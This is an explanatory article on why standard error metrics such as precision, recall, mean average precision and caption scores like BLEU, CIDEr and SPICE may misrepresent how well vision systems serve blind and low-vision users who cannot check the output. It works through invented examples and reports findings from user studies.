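# Error Metrics for Vision Systems Whose Users Cannot Verify the Output

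## Relying on a vision system without being able to check it

Blind and low vision (BLV) people use cameras and software to read labels, identify objects and learn what a photograph or a room contains. This software, called a vision system, turns an image into labels, warnings, descriptions or answers, which reach the user through speech, braille, touch or magnification. The output is sometimes wrong, and users often cannot tell when. Developers usually evaluate vision systems by counting wrong outputs, but since at least 2017 accessibility researchers have questioned whether such counts suit people who cannot check the output.

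A respondent to a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication. The tool answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent, quoted in *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), called the error obvious and resolved to confirm such readings with a human from then on. But if the tool had made a more plausible error, such as saying to apply the cream four times a day when the label said twice, nothing about the feel of the tube would have alerted the respondent. A sighted person would have caught either error by looking at the label.

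Vision systems do make errors that their users may not notice. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 20 blind and low-vision people to keep a two-week diary of their use of a description app in late 2024. The app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, sometimes gave wrong addresses, cooking times and medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold on it. The app replied that no mold was visible, but a friend standing nearby saw some.

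### The systems and the people who use them

An object detector searches an image for items on a fixed list and returns a label for each one it finds, usually with its position. A captioning system returns a sentence about the image as a whole. A vision-language model takes an image and text and replies in text, so a user who has heard that a packet contains cookies can then ask how much sugar is in a serving.

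Most current apps combine several of these. TapTapSee identifies objects. Microsoft's Seeing AI reads text, names colors and describes scenes, and Envision AI reads text and recognizes objects; both now include vision-language models. Be My Eyes began in 2015 by connecting blind callers with sighted volunteers over video, and in March 2023 it added Be My AI, which describes a photograph and answers questions about it. In March 2026 Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had passed one million blind and low vision users, including those who use the volunteer calls as well as the AI. Smart glasses are the newest way to get this kind of help. Moon (2026), in *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses*, reports a donation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to an Irish sight-loss charity. Wearers can also call a trusted contact through Be My Eyes by voice.

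In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey of 1,735 US adults, 79% of blind and low-vision (BLV) respondents used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Hanuschock and Silverman analyzed the answers of 290 BLV users and found that 51% did so at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Of those 290, 93% used it to read text, and about three quarters used it for photographs, for scenes, and for details such as what is in a can.

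Newer models describe scenes much better than older ones. In an earlier diary study of a captioning model with no large language model behind it, the same research group gave only 32% of 316 descriptions full marks for accuracy. With GPT-4o, 91.8% of first descriptions contained only details that the image supported. The comparison is rough because the group changed its scoring rules between the studies. GPT-4o did worse on follow-up questions. Of the 549 that could be answered from the photograph, 22.2% got a partly or wholly wrong reply, and the share was 34.6% for questions about text and graphics. Participants still rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates are out of date. But a lower error rate would not show whether users can tell the remaining errors from correct answers.

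### Basic terms

Verification is finding out, by any method, whether a particular output is right. An undetected error is a wrong output that the user accepts as right. Ground truth is the answer that the evaluator treats as correct for a test image. For the tube of medication, it would be the directions a sighted person copied from the label.

The other basic terms are easiest to explain with counts. Suppose an app uses a detector to announce staircases, and an evaluator tests it on 100 photographs, 20 of which show a staircase. For each photograph, the detector computes a confidence, the probability it assigns to its output, and the app speaks only when the confidence is above a level the developer has chosen. The table gives invented results for two levels.

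| App speaks above | Staircases correctly reported | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% confidence | 18 | 2 | 6 | 18 of 24 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 90% confidence | 9 | 11 | 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

A miss is a staircase that the app fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a staircase where there is none. Precision is the share of reported staircases that are really there. Recall is the share of real staircases that the app reports. Raising the confidence level improves precision here but greatly reduces recall. The counts don't show how many of the six false alarms the user noticed. A miss produces no report, so the user has nothing to check.

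### The claim about error metrics

Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* that error metrics for many vision systems "may not be adequate to capture the end-user experience", particularly where a disability may prevent the user from verifying the output. Their example is a blind person who must rely on an object detector.

An error rate ranks two systems fairly for users if they catch about the same share of each system's errors and the errors do similar damage. Suppose two apps read medicine labels for blind users. App A misreads 10 labels in 100, and its users catch nine of those errors because the misreadings are nonsense. App B misreads five in 100, and its users catch only one because the misreadings are plausible. App B has half App A's error rate but leaves its users with four undetected errors instead of one. Sighted users would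 catch nearly all of both apps' errors by looking at the label, so App B would be better for them.

Morris (2020) expanded the sentence into a passage on error in *AI and Accessibility*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*. Morris starts from the same premise and applies it to how developers configure a system as well as how they score it. The balance between precision and recall may have to change with the user. A system that labels pictures for a sighted person's image search may need a quite different confidence level when it labels scenes for a blind pedestrian, whose safety may depend on the label. Morris does not say whether the pedestrian's level should be higher or lower, and the answer is not obvious. In the staircase example, the stricter setting avoids five false alarms but misses 11 of the 20 staircases.

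Morris also wants error metrics to be intelligible to users, and calls translating confidence values into something a user can act on an open challenge. Here the term means the numbers that a running system attaches to its own answers. Guo and colleagues are concerned with scores that an evaluator computes over a test set, and a developer could fix either kind of metric without changing the other.

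Both publications are position papers, and neither reports a new experiment. Guo and colleagues explain that wording such as "may cause" marks hypotheses that still need systematic testing. The two papers cite little evidence on this point, and Guo and colleagues support their sentence with a single citation. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind Twitter users go through tweets with automatic captions, then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Participants tended to trust the captions, even when they were wrong. One of the six said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

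MacLeod and colleagues had already made a large part of the argument about metrics. Researchers judged captions by their similarity to what sighted people wrote, or asked sighted people who could see the image to rate them. These methods suited purposes such as image search, they noted, but needed rethinking once platforms began to offer the same captions to blind users.

Morris also cites *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text* (2017), in which Salisbury, Kamar and Morris paired online workers to discuss pictures from 85 tweets. One worker could see the picture, and the other had to learn about it by asking questions. Wrong automatic captions misled the second worker so badly that the conversation did not fully correct the misunderstanding. However, the workers who played the blind role were presumably sighted, and only seven blind or visually impaired people took part in an additional test. Morris's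 column presents the result as a finding about blind users, but later warns against simulating disability because sighted people in blindfolds do not behave like people who have been blind for years.

Neither study was designed to test whether a standard metric tracks blind users' experiences. Morris is also an author on all four publications, so their agreement is not independent support. In 2020, the claim had a good argument but little data to support it.

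The premise, at least, has since gained support. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on descriptions of 3D models for blind and low-vision (BLV) makers, treats the difficulty of checking output as established and calls it a "verification asymmetry". In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 21% of BLV users said that a mistake in an AI description had harmed them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users are harmed more often because they cannot check the output by eye, and because some use it for riskier material such as financial and medical documents. BLV users also use AI descriptions far more often, which would raise the figure by itself, and the survey does not separate these causes. Respondents could report only the mistakes they knew about, so the 21% does not account for undiscovered errors that caused harm.

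### How much a user can check

For many tasks, BLV users can verify the output to some extent. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind and one with low vision, and found that they checked their apps in many ways. One could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another, whose app had announced a possible ice pop, felt the cellophane around the package and recognized corn on the cob. When an app reads out a web address ending in "dot corn", experienced users automatically understand it as "dot com". A regular at a bar rejected a description from Be My AI because it listed brands that the bar did not sell.

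Users can make checks like these only if they can feel, hear or smell the answer, or know roughly what to expect. Touch helps little when two products have similar packaging. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), which surveyed 86 BLV users, cites an earlier test in which participants identified only half of the errors that a recognizer made on common foods such as soda and chips, possibly because the items were similar in shape and size. Context doesn't reveal an error when the wrong answer is plausible. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees used Seeing AI to read work paperwork dated "10/01" and heard a deadline of October 1st, but the date was January 10th. Context also misled some of MacLeod and colleagues' participants, who thought up explanations for captions that did not fit the tweet.

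A second app provides only a partial check. When one interviewee photographed a room, one app answered "clock" and another "hat", which gave reason to doubt both answers but didn't show which to choose. Remaining sight is also a partial check, since a person who can make out a brand name under magnification may still be unable to read the dosage printed below it.

Asking a sighted person is usually the most reliable check. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) notes that BLV people often do this when the stakes are high. But the sighted person has to be present or on a call, and the user has to be willing to show them the document. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of description users said they would rather have sensitive information read by an AI tool that kept no images than by a human reader. People would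 therefore prefer not to have anyone check some of the documents in which an error would do the most harm.

Checking takes effort even when the output is right. An interviewee who worked in schools doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in the staff room, waited for colleagues to finish talking, and asked them. The machine was there. Other interviewees avoided asking questions, such as whether a shirt had a stain, when they could not check the answer and the apps were likely to get it wrong. An evaluator who takes test questions only from what people already ask will tend to miss such questions.

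Whether a user can verify the output thus depends on the person and the task, and it can differ between two questions about the same object. Someone who recognizes the corn by its wrapping may have no way to check the date on the label.

Deaf users of automatic speech captions are in a similar position, since those who are profoundly deaf have to trust the captions. Guo and colleagues make the parallel point about Word Error Rate, the usual score for speech recognition, which is the number of words a system replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. Among the caption users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 13 of the 54 who were deaf or hard of hearing (24%) reported a mistake that had affected them badly, compared with 4% of nondisabled users. The deaf and hard-of-hearing group was small and used captions more often. One caption user said captions had given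 the wrong date for their naturalization ceremony.

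## What object detection scores leave out

Mean average precision, the standard score for object detectors, gives every class of object the same weight, much as Word Error Rate gives a wrong filler word the same weight as a wrong date for a ceremony. Evaluators compute it from a set of labeled images, without observing users or testing the detector while someone walks.

### How the scoring works

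The evaluator starts with images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named its class. The detector returns its own boxes for the same images, each with a class and a confidence score.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes overlap. It is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a person drew a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high around a step, and the detector returned a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 40 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6.

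The evaluator chooses a minimum IoU, often 0.5, then goes through the detector's boxes for each class from most to least confident. A box is correct if it reaches the minimum IoU with a real object that no earlier box has matched. Every other box is a false alarm, including a second box on the same object. A real object that no box matches is a miss.

The table shows invented results for a test set with four real steps, for which the detector returned six boxes.

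| Confidence | What the box covers | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Step 1 | Correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | A doormat | False alarm | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | Step 2 | Correct | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | Step 3 | Correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | Step 3 again | False alarm | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | Step 4, with an IoU of 0.45 | False alarm | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/4 |

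Each row gives the precision and recall of an app that speaks at that confidence or above. Plotting precision against recall for all the rows gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. For a short list, one can add up the precision at each newly found step, count zero for a step the detector never found, and divide by the number of real steps:

AP = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.60

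Many benchmarks first smooth the curve by replacing each precision value with the highest precision at the same or greater recall, which would raise this AP to about 0.63. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP across all classes.

AP depends heavily on the minimum IoU. In the table, the sixth box is on a real step but overlaps it too loosely, so it counts as both a false alarm and a miss. With a minimum of 0.4, the box would count as correct and the AP would be 0.77. A blind user would hear "step" in either case because the app never reads out the box, so part of a speech app's score measures how closely the boxes fit rather than what the user hears.

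Tracing objects precisely does matter for an app like NavSight, which outlines or colors curbs, cars and other outdoor objects on a phone screen for people with low vision. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the app's detector on 21 classes. The detector traces shapes instead of drawing boxes, but mAP is calculated the same way. Its mAP was 0.588 at a minimum IoU of 0.5 and 0.305 at 0.75. The average over ten minimums from 0.5 to 0.95, which is what researchers usually mean by mAP without a number, was 0.318.

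A detector can make a dangerous mistake and still get a high IoU, because IoU gives every pixel the same weight. If the true sidewalk covers 1,000 pixels and the detector labels all of it as sidewalk, plus 50 pixels of the drop beyond the curb, the IoU is 1,000 / 1,050, or about 0.95.

### Two detectors with the same mean

Suppose a developer has to choose between two detectors for a walking aid. The figures are invented.

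| | AP on chairs | AP on downward steps | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Detector B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The mAP is no basis for choosing between A and B. But someone who walks into a chair will usually get a bruise, while someone who walks off an unannounced step may fall. B is therefore the better choice for a walking aid, though A is better for an app that helps someone find a seat in a waiting room.

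NavSight's detector has an imbalance of this kind. Wu and colleagues also measured how often it missed objects and how often it marked something wrongly at the app's confidence level of 0.4.

| Class | AP | Real objects missed | Marked objects that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.519 | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Pedestrian | 0.399 | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Curb | 0.297 | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Sidewalk | 0.221 | 52.3% | 31.1% |
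| Crosswalk | 0.167 | 79.1% | 28.4% |

The detector missed almost four in five crosswalks, but its mAP of 0.318 over all 21 classes doesn't show this. Fire hydrants had the highest AP, at 0.612. The test set had only 16 hydrants, yet they counted as much toward the mean as the 2,766 curbs.

Object detection scores cover only the classes the developer chose to include. NavSight had no class for stairs or potholes, and in a field study with 12 people with low vision, seven asked for detection of stairs and seven for detection of potholes and uneven ground. Adding these classes might well have lowered the mAP while making the app more useful.

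### Distance, path and timing

A chair on the far side of a room and a chair one pace ahead count the same in AP. The bounding boxes used for scoring don't record how far away an object is or whether the user is walking toward it. Most objects in a busy scene need no warning. For *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation*, Tourki, Prevel and colleagues (2025) recorded 30,000 frames on sidewalks, on a campus and in train stations with NOA, a shoulder-worn device with depth cameras. Each frame showed 7.4 objects on average, and only about 2% of the objects called for a warning.

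To decide when a device should warn about an object, researchers interviewed mobility trainers and people with vision impairment. Preferences varied a lot, so the researchers settled on a compromise in which the warning starts at least three seconds before an object comes within one meter of the user and lasts until the object is more than two meters away. They then compared each method's warnings with these ideal warnings, object by object and frame by frame. They scored each method using IoU over time instead of area, dividing the number of frames in which both warnings were active by the number in which at least one was.

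Tourki and colleagues compared three methods. One warned about anything close, one estimated the time until contact, and one used a model from driver assistance that estimates the probability of a collision. On the real recordings, the collision model scored 67% and the other two each scored 51%. All three depended on software that tracked each object from frame to frame and smoothed the warnings. Without it, they scored between 18% and 28%, and the simple distance rule did best.

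A further test used a simulator that supplied the exact position and speed of every object, which is better information than any detector could give. The distance rule still scored only 69% without smoothing, and the collision model 87%. So a device can warn at the wrong times even if its detector draws perfect boxes. These scores are probably somewhat high, because the researchers tuned each method's settings for its best performance. They also treated a missed warning and a false one as equally bad.

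AP also leaves out delay. *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten of 15 blind and low-vision interviewees said delays in changing surroundings could lead to failure or injury, and one wanted obstacle warnings accurate "to half a second". Some developers now time their devices. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) reports a mean reaction time of 1.1 seconds in a cluttered corridor, during which a person walking at one meter per second covers 1.1 meters. Obstacle avoidance succeeded in 28 of 30 trials there (93%), but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 98%.

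*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test for vision-language models that includes timing. Part of it consists of 530 videos, about 44 hours, that visually impaired people recorded. Annotators marked when each event that mattered to the walker started and ended. The model has to raise an alert at the right moment without being asked, and stay silent when nothing relevant is happening. The models tested had particular trouble with this task. Driving research already has metrics for similar purposes. *MC-Risk* (2026), on predicting risks to vehicles, uses one that penalizes late errors more heavily and another that measures how stable the output is over time.

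Stable detection matters because a walking aid processes many frames a second. NavSight handles about 25, so a detector that recognizes a bench in every other frame can make the bench's outline appear and disappear a dozen times a second. Five of NavSight's 12 users complained that the flickering was distracting and irritating. In a speech app, the same fault could repeat an announcement over and over. Tourki and colleagues dealt with it by requiring several consecutive frames with a predicted collision before a warning starts, and several without one before it stops. But this delays the warning. NOA's cameras take 15 frames a second, so waiting for three frames would add a fifth of a second.

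Users disagree about repeated alerts. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), blind and visually impaired participants liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once at a distance and once when it was near. But testers of the headset app in *MR.NAVI* (2025) thought its continuous audio might overwhelm people. Frequent alerts can also drown out the sounds that blind people listen to while walking, and 14 of Zhao and colleagues' 15 interviewees wanted audio that left their ears free. An evaluator could count the announcements for each obstacle and record how far away the obstacle was each time.

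Scores from single images can also make a detector look worse than it is in use. A detector that misses a sidewalk in half of all photographs may still catch it within a fraction of a second on video. This could be one reason every NavSight user's median rating of its accuracy was at least 3 out of 5, even though it missed more than half of the sidewalks in the test images. Another possible reason is that the users did not notice some of the misses.

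### Choosing one threshold

AP summarizes a detector's results across all confidence levels, but a user gets the app at only one, the operating threshold. In the invented list of steps, an app that announces detections above 0.7 confidence finds two of the four steps, and one that announces detections above 0.5 finds three. Each app gives one false alarm. Both have an AP of 0.60 because they use the same detector.

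For the same reason, a class with a higher AP can also have a higher miss rate in use. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, NavSight's detector had a slightly higher AP on crosswalks (0.354) than on rail tracks (0.333), but at the app's threshold it missed 79% of the crosswalks and 67% of the rail tracks.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that there is a hazard. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of staying silent about a real hazard. If the app warns, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Warning is the better choice when

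p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

and solving for p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose missing a downward step is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, which makes the user pause for a moment. The app should then warn whenever p, the probability that there is a step, is above 1/51, or about 2%. If both errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

Identifying an object often reverses which error is worse. Suppose an app names a medicine from a photograph of the bottle. A wrong name could carry a penalty of 50, because the user may swallow the wrong pill. Failing to give a correct name might carry a penalty of 1, because the user can take another photograph or ask someone. The same formula now gives 50/51, so the app should name the medicine only if it is about 98% sure. A product that both warns of hazards and identifies objects needs two thresholds, even if one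 model does all the recognition. It also needs a way for a hazard alert to interrupt a description. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news item about a review of such products, reports that the major commercial ones lack this feature.

Weighting the errors also settles whether a blind pedestrian needs a stricter or a more lenient confidence level, which Morris left open. If a miss has a weight of 50 and a false alarm a weight of 1, the errors of the invented staircase app described earlier add up to 2 × 50 + 6 = 106 at the 50% level and 11 × 50 + 1 = 551 at the 90% level. The stricter 90% level would be better only if a false alarm had more than 1.8 times the weight of a miss.

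For simplicity, the formula assumes that a correct warning has no drawbacks and always prevents the harm. It also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the cases to which the detector assigns a probability of 2% are hazards. A detector's raw confidence scores may be far from calibrated, especially at the low end of the scale, where a hazard threshold would lie.

The assumption that every false alarm does the same harm causes more trouble. About 2% of the objects in NOA's recordings called for a warning. If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a missed warning a weight of 50, a device that could not tell the objects apart would score about as well by warning of all of them as by staying silent. It would give 49 false warnings for every real one, and users would stop listening to it. The first false alarm of a walk may only make the user pause for a moment, but after fifty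 the user may ignore the next real warning. A developer can allow for this by setting C_false higher or by limiting the number of false alarms per minute of walking.

### Which errors people accept

Realistic estimates of how much each error matters have to come from users, and researchers have been asking blind people about this for about ten years. *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) reports an online survey in which 41 blind people judged three types of error that an indoor navigation aid might make. They found some more acceptable than others, and their answers varied with the social and physical setting. The respondents were predicting their reactions to a device rather than describing errors they had experienced. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) examined how the context of use affects blind people's acceptance of such errors.

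*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) summarizes earlier research on navigation aids, which found that some errors are manageable in familiar places but become a problem when they could embarrass the user in front of bystanders. In the formula, C_false is higher on a crowded platform than in an empty corridor at home, so a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other.

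In a more recent field study by Wu and colleagues, 12 participants used a working app, NavSight, outdoors on five to 12 days each, filled in a daily survey and gave an interview at the end. They judged errors mainly by their consequences. Five found false alarms occasionally helpful, because the wrongly marked object could still be a hazard. For example, NavSight marked a car stopper in a parking lot as a curb, and a person can trip over either. One participant found that the app helped her get around a shopping mall by marking the aisles as sidewalks.

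Errors that hid a hazard worried the participants much more. Two reported that the app had colored a step as part of the sidewalk, which concealed the change in height. Another said a badly placed boundary could lead her toward danger. Coloring the step as sidewalk would at most lower the IoU score of an otherwise correct sidewalk.

This supports a lenient threshold for hazards, with reservations. All 12 participants had some sight and noticed errors by comparing the screen with what they saw, so they could dismiss a false alarm at a glance. A totally blind person might have to stop and search with a cane, which takes longer and may be awkward in public. Even among the participants, two lost trust in the app because it marked objects that were not on its list while missing objects that were. One saw it mark a drink bottle on the ground as a pole and ignore a bench nearby.

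### Weighting the score by hazard

The easiest way to include consequences is to replace the plain mean with a weighted one. If downward steps count five times as much as chairs, Detector A's score falls from 0.70 to 0.57 and Detector B's rises to 0.83. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for outdoor navigation, prioritizing safety-critical classes and errors that conceal hazards, but they do not propose a formula.

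Valls and Sanchez-Riera (2026) weight hazards by type in *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision*. They asked four vision-language models released between 2021 and 2024 yes-or-no questions about more than 800 street images from 20 cities. The main questions covered eight kinds of hazard. Construction, bad surfaces and walking outside the sidewalk had a weight of 1.0, crossings, stairs and obstacles 0.6, and crowds and vehicles 0.3. They gave each image a risk score between 0 and 1 by adding the hazard's weight for each "yes", subtracting a small part of it for each "no", and dividing the result by the sum of the weights.

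The results for each hazard show why plain accuracy would be a poor measure. The best model, Qwen-VL, answered 95% of the questions about stairs correctly but recognized only 20% of the stairs. Most images had no stairs, so it could be right nearly every time by answering "no". It recognized 17% of construction sites and 70% of vehicles.

But comparing models by their weighted scores can favor one that misses more hazards. Valls and Sanchez-Riera measured the average difference between each model's risk scores and those computed from human answers. InstructBLIP had the smallest difference, 0.12, although it missed 66% of hazards. Qwen-VL missed 30% and had a difference of 0.14. This measure treats underestimating the risk the same as overestimating it. Part of the mismatch may also come from follow-up questions, which count toward the misses but not toward the risk score.

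The alternative is to assign a weight to each type of error. The published rates imply that the right answer was "yes" for about 35% of the questions. The table applies those rates to 1,000 questions with the same share, counting a wrong "no" as a miss and a wrong "yes" as a false alarm.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
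| Qwen-VL | 105 | 124 | 229 | 5,374 |
| LLaVA | 179 | 91 | 270 | 9,041 |
| InstructBLIP | 231 | 59 | 290 | 11,609 |
| ViLT | 46 | 624 | 670 | 2,924 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0 | 650 | 650 | 650 |

If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, Qwen-VL is the best of the four models. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the best is ViLT, which answered "yes" to 96% of the questions where the answer was "no". Valls and Sanchez-Riera consider it unusable for that reason. With that weighting, a program that always answers "yes" would beat all four. Anyone who weights misses this heavily should include such a program in the comparison and set a separate limit on false alarms. Newer models would make fewer errors of both kinds, but their ranking would still depend on how the errors are weighted.

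There is also no obvious set of weights to adopt. Vehicles have the lowest weight in Valls and Sanchez-Riera's scheme, but four of NavSight's users put moving objects such as vehicles and bicycles in a separate group because they considered them the greater risk. Another user was more worried about curbs and other low objects that are easy to trip over. An evaluator can compute the score under several sets of weights and check whether the same detector ranks first each time.

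### What average precision is good for

AP is useful because it lets developers compare detectors without a user study and does not depend on any one use. A developer who trains a new version every week can't run a user study on each. Wu and colleagues could compare two versions of their detector on 2,000 labeled images, whereas their field study needed 12 participants for a week or more, at $200 each. The harm an error does and the right threshold also differ between apps, and a research group that publishes a detector doesn't know whether others will use it to find chairs or to warn of steps.

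This argument holds well when one detector has higher precision than another at every level of recall. For any number of misses, it gives fewer false alarms, so it does less total harm however the two errors are weighted. NavSight came close to this when training on street scenes raised its mAP from 0.136 to 0.318 and improved AP for every class except benches. A higher AP doesn't prove that precision is higher at every level of recall, but with gains this broad, few users would be better off with the old version.

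The argument fails when the curves cross or when one detector is better on some classes and worse on others, as with the invented detectors A and B. The choice then depends on how the detector will be used, so a score that doesn't account for use can't determine it. The evaluator usually has the missing numbers already, because computing mAP requires the AP of every class and the full list of boxes with their confidences. Publishing the misses and false alarms for each class at the operating threshold takes little extra work.

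Measuring distance, path and delay requires new data, because reweighting cannot recover them from still images. A developer can use AP to choose two or three detectors, then run those on video of people walking, with the warnings switched on. The last step is to compare people with and without the device. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports such a comparison for Mobilio, an app that gives directions and obstacle warnings through audio beeps. In early tests, people who used Mobilio with a cane hit significantly fewer obstacles than people who used Google Maps with a cane.

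## What captioning scores leave out

An evaluator can check each label from an object detector against the ground truth, but an image can have many correct captions. Most caption scores therefore measure similarity instead of counting right and wrong answers, although one wrong word can make an otherwise good caption dangerous. A reference-based metric compares the caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same image. A reference-free metric uses only the image and the caption, usually with a model trained to match pictures and text.

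### Comparing a caption with references

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed their metric for machine translation, and captioning researchers later adopted it. The evaluator takes every phrase of one, two, three and four words in a caption and looks for it in the references. The precision for each length, p1 to p4, is the share of phrases found. A repeated phrase counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so a caption that consists of "the" seven times gets 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". The score is

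BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of captions that are too short. BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise, where c is the total number of words in the captions and r is the total number in the references closest to them in length.

METEOR, another translation metric, also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. It combines precision with recall (the share of the reference's words that the caption contains) and lowers the score when the matched words are in a different order.

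Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted informative phrases to count more than common ones. They give each phrase a weight:

weight = (phrase's share of the sentence) × log(all images / images with the phrase in a reference)

A phrase that occurs in the references for every image gets a weight of zero. The weights turn the caption into a list of numbers, g(c), and each reference into a list g(s). For phrases of n words, the score is the average over all references of the cosine between the two lists:

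CIDEr_n = average of [g(c) · g(s)] / [|g(c)| × |g(s)|]

The cosine is 1 if both sentences have the same phrases in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. CIDEr is the mean of the cosines for phrases of one to four words. It is meant to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write. Vedantam and colleagues note that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like".

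*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando et al., 2016) compares statements instead of phrases. A parser breaks "a young girl standing on top of a tennis court" into statements such as "there is a girl", "the girl is young" and "the girl is on the court". Precision is the share of the caption's statements that also appear in the references, and recall is the share of the references' statements that also appear in the caption.

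SPICE = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

None of these four calculations uses the image.

### A wrong dose with a high score

The table shows scores for three captions against one reference, "a bottle of ibuprofen 200 mg tablets". BLEU here counts only single words and word pairs, because the second caption shares no three-word phrase with the reference and would otherwise score 0.

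| Caption | Matching words | Matching word pairs | BLEU | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a bottle of ibuprofen 800 mg tablets" (wrong) | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| "ibuprofen pills 200 mg each" (correct) | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| "a bottle of ibuprofen 200 mg tablets expires March 2027" (correct) | 7 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

CIDEr depends on how common each phrase is. The figures are based on the assumption that "a" and "of" occur in the references for every image, "bottle" for one image in ten and each other word for one in a hundred, and that all longer phrases are equally rare. For SPICE, the reference caption contains five statements: there is a bottle, there are tablets, the tablets are in the bottle, they are ibuprofen, and they are 200 mg. Only the last of these is wrong in the incorrect caption. A real parser might divide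 the sentence differently.

All three metrics rank the caption with the wrong dose above "ibuprofen pills 200 mg each". METEOR probably would too, because even if it matched "pills" with "tablets", the correct caption would match four of the reference's seven words and the wrong one would match six. BLEU also ranks the wrong dose above the caption that adds an expiry date, because every word not in the reference lowers precision.

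The example does not show that these metrics rank whole systems wrongly. Evaluators usually have several references for each image and average over thousands of images. Adding one more reference, "200 mg ibuprofen pills", raises the short correct caption's BLEU from 0.26 to 0.63, though this is still below 0.76. Papineni and colleagues say that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a test set. Unlucky wording lowers every system's score, so its effect should cancel out in comparisons between systems.

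Adding more reference captions corrects for differences in wording but not for misread numbers. Suppose two systems each write seven-word captions for 100 medicine labels. System A misreads the dose on five labels and otherwise matches the references exactly. System B gets every dose right but writes "pills" instead of "tablets" on ten. System A matches 695 of 700 words and System B matches 690, so A has the higher precision. Adding references that say "pills" would raise B's score, but the five wrong doses would still lower A's precision by less than one percentage point.

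The metrics do detect some errors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 32,000 pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" changed to "bicycle". With one reference caption, BLEU scored the correct caption higher in 66.5% of pairs and CIDEr in 82.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. With four references, the figures rose to 82.6% and 90.6%. But the captions in each pair were otherwise identical, which makes the test easier than the ibuprofen example.

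Average scores can also distinguish systems that differ greatly in accuracy. Anderson and colleagues compared metric scores with crowdworkers' ratings for 15 systems from a 2015 captioning contest and a set of human captions. The scores correlated with rated correctness at 0.58 for BLEU, 0.81 for CIDEr and 0.89 for SPICE, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. BLEU and CIDEr correlated negatively with rated detail (−0.63 and −0.21), so systems with more detailed captions tended to score lower. Only SPICE correlated positively with detail, at 0.46.

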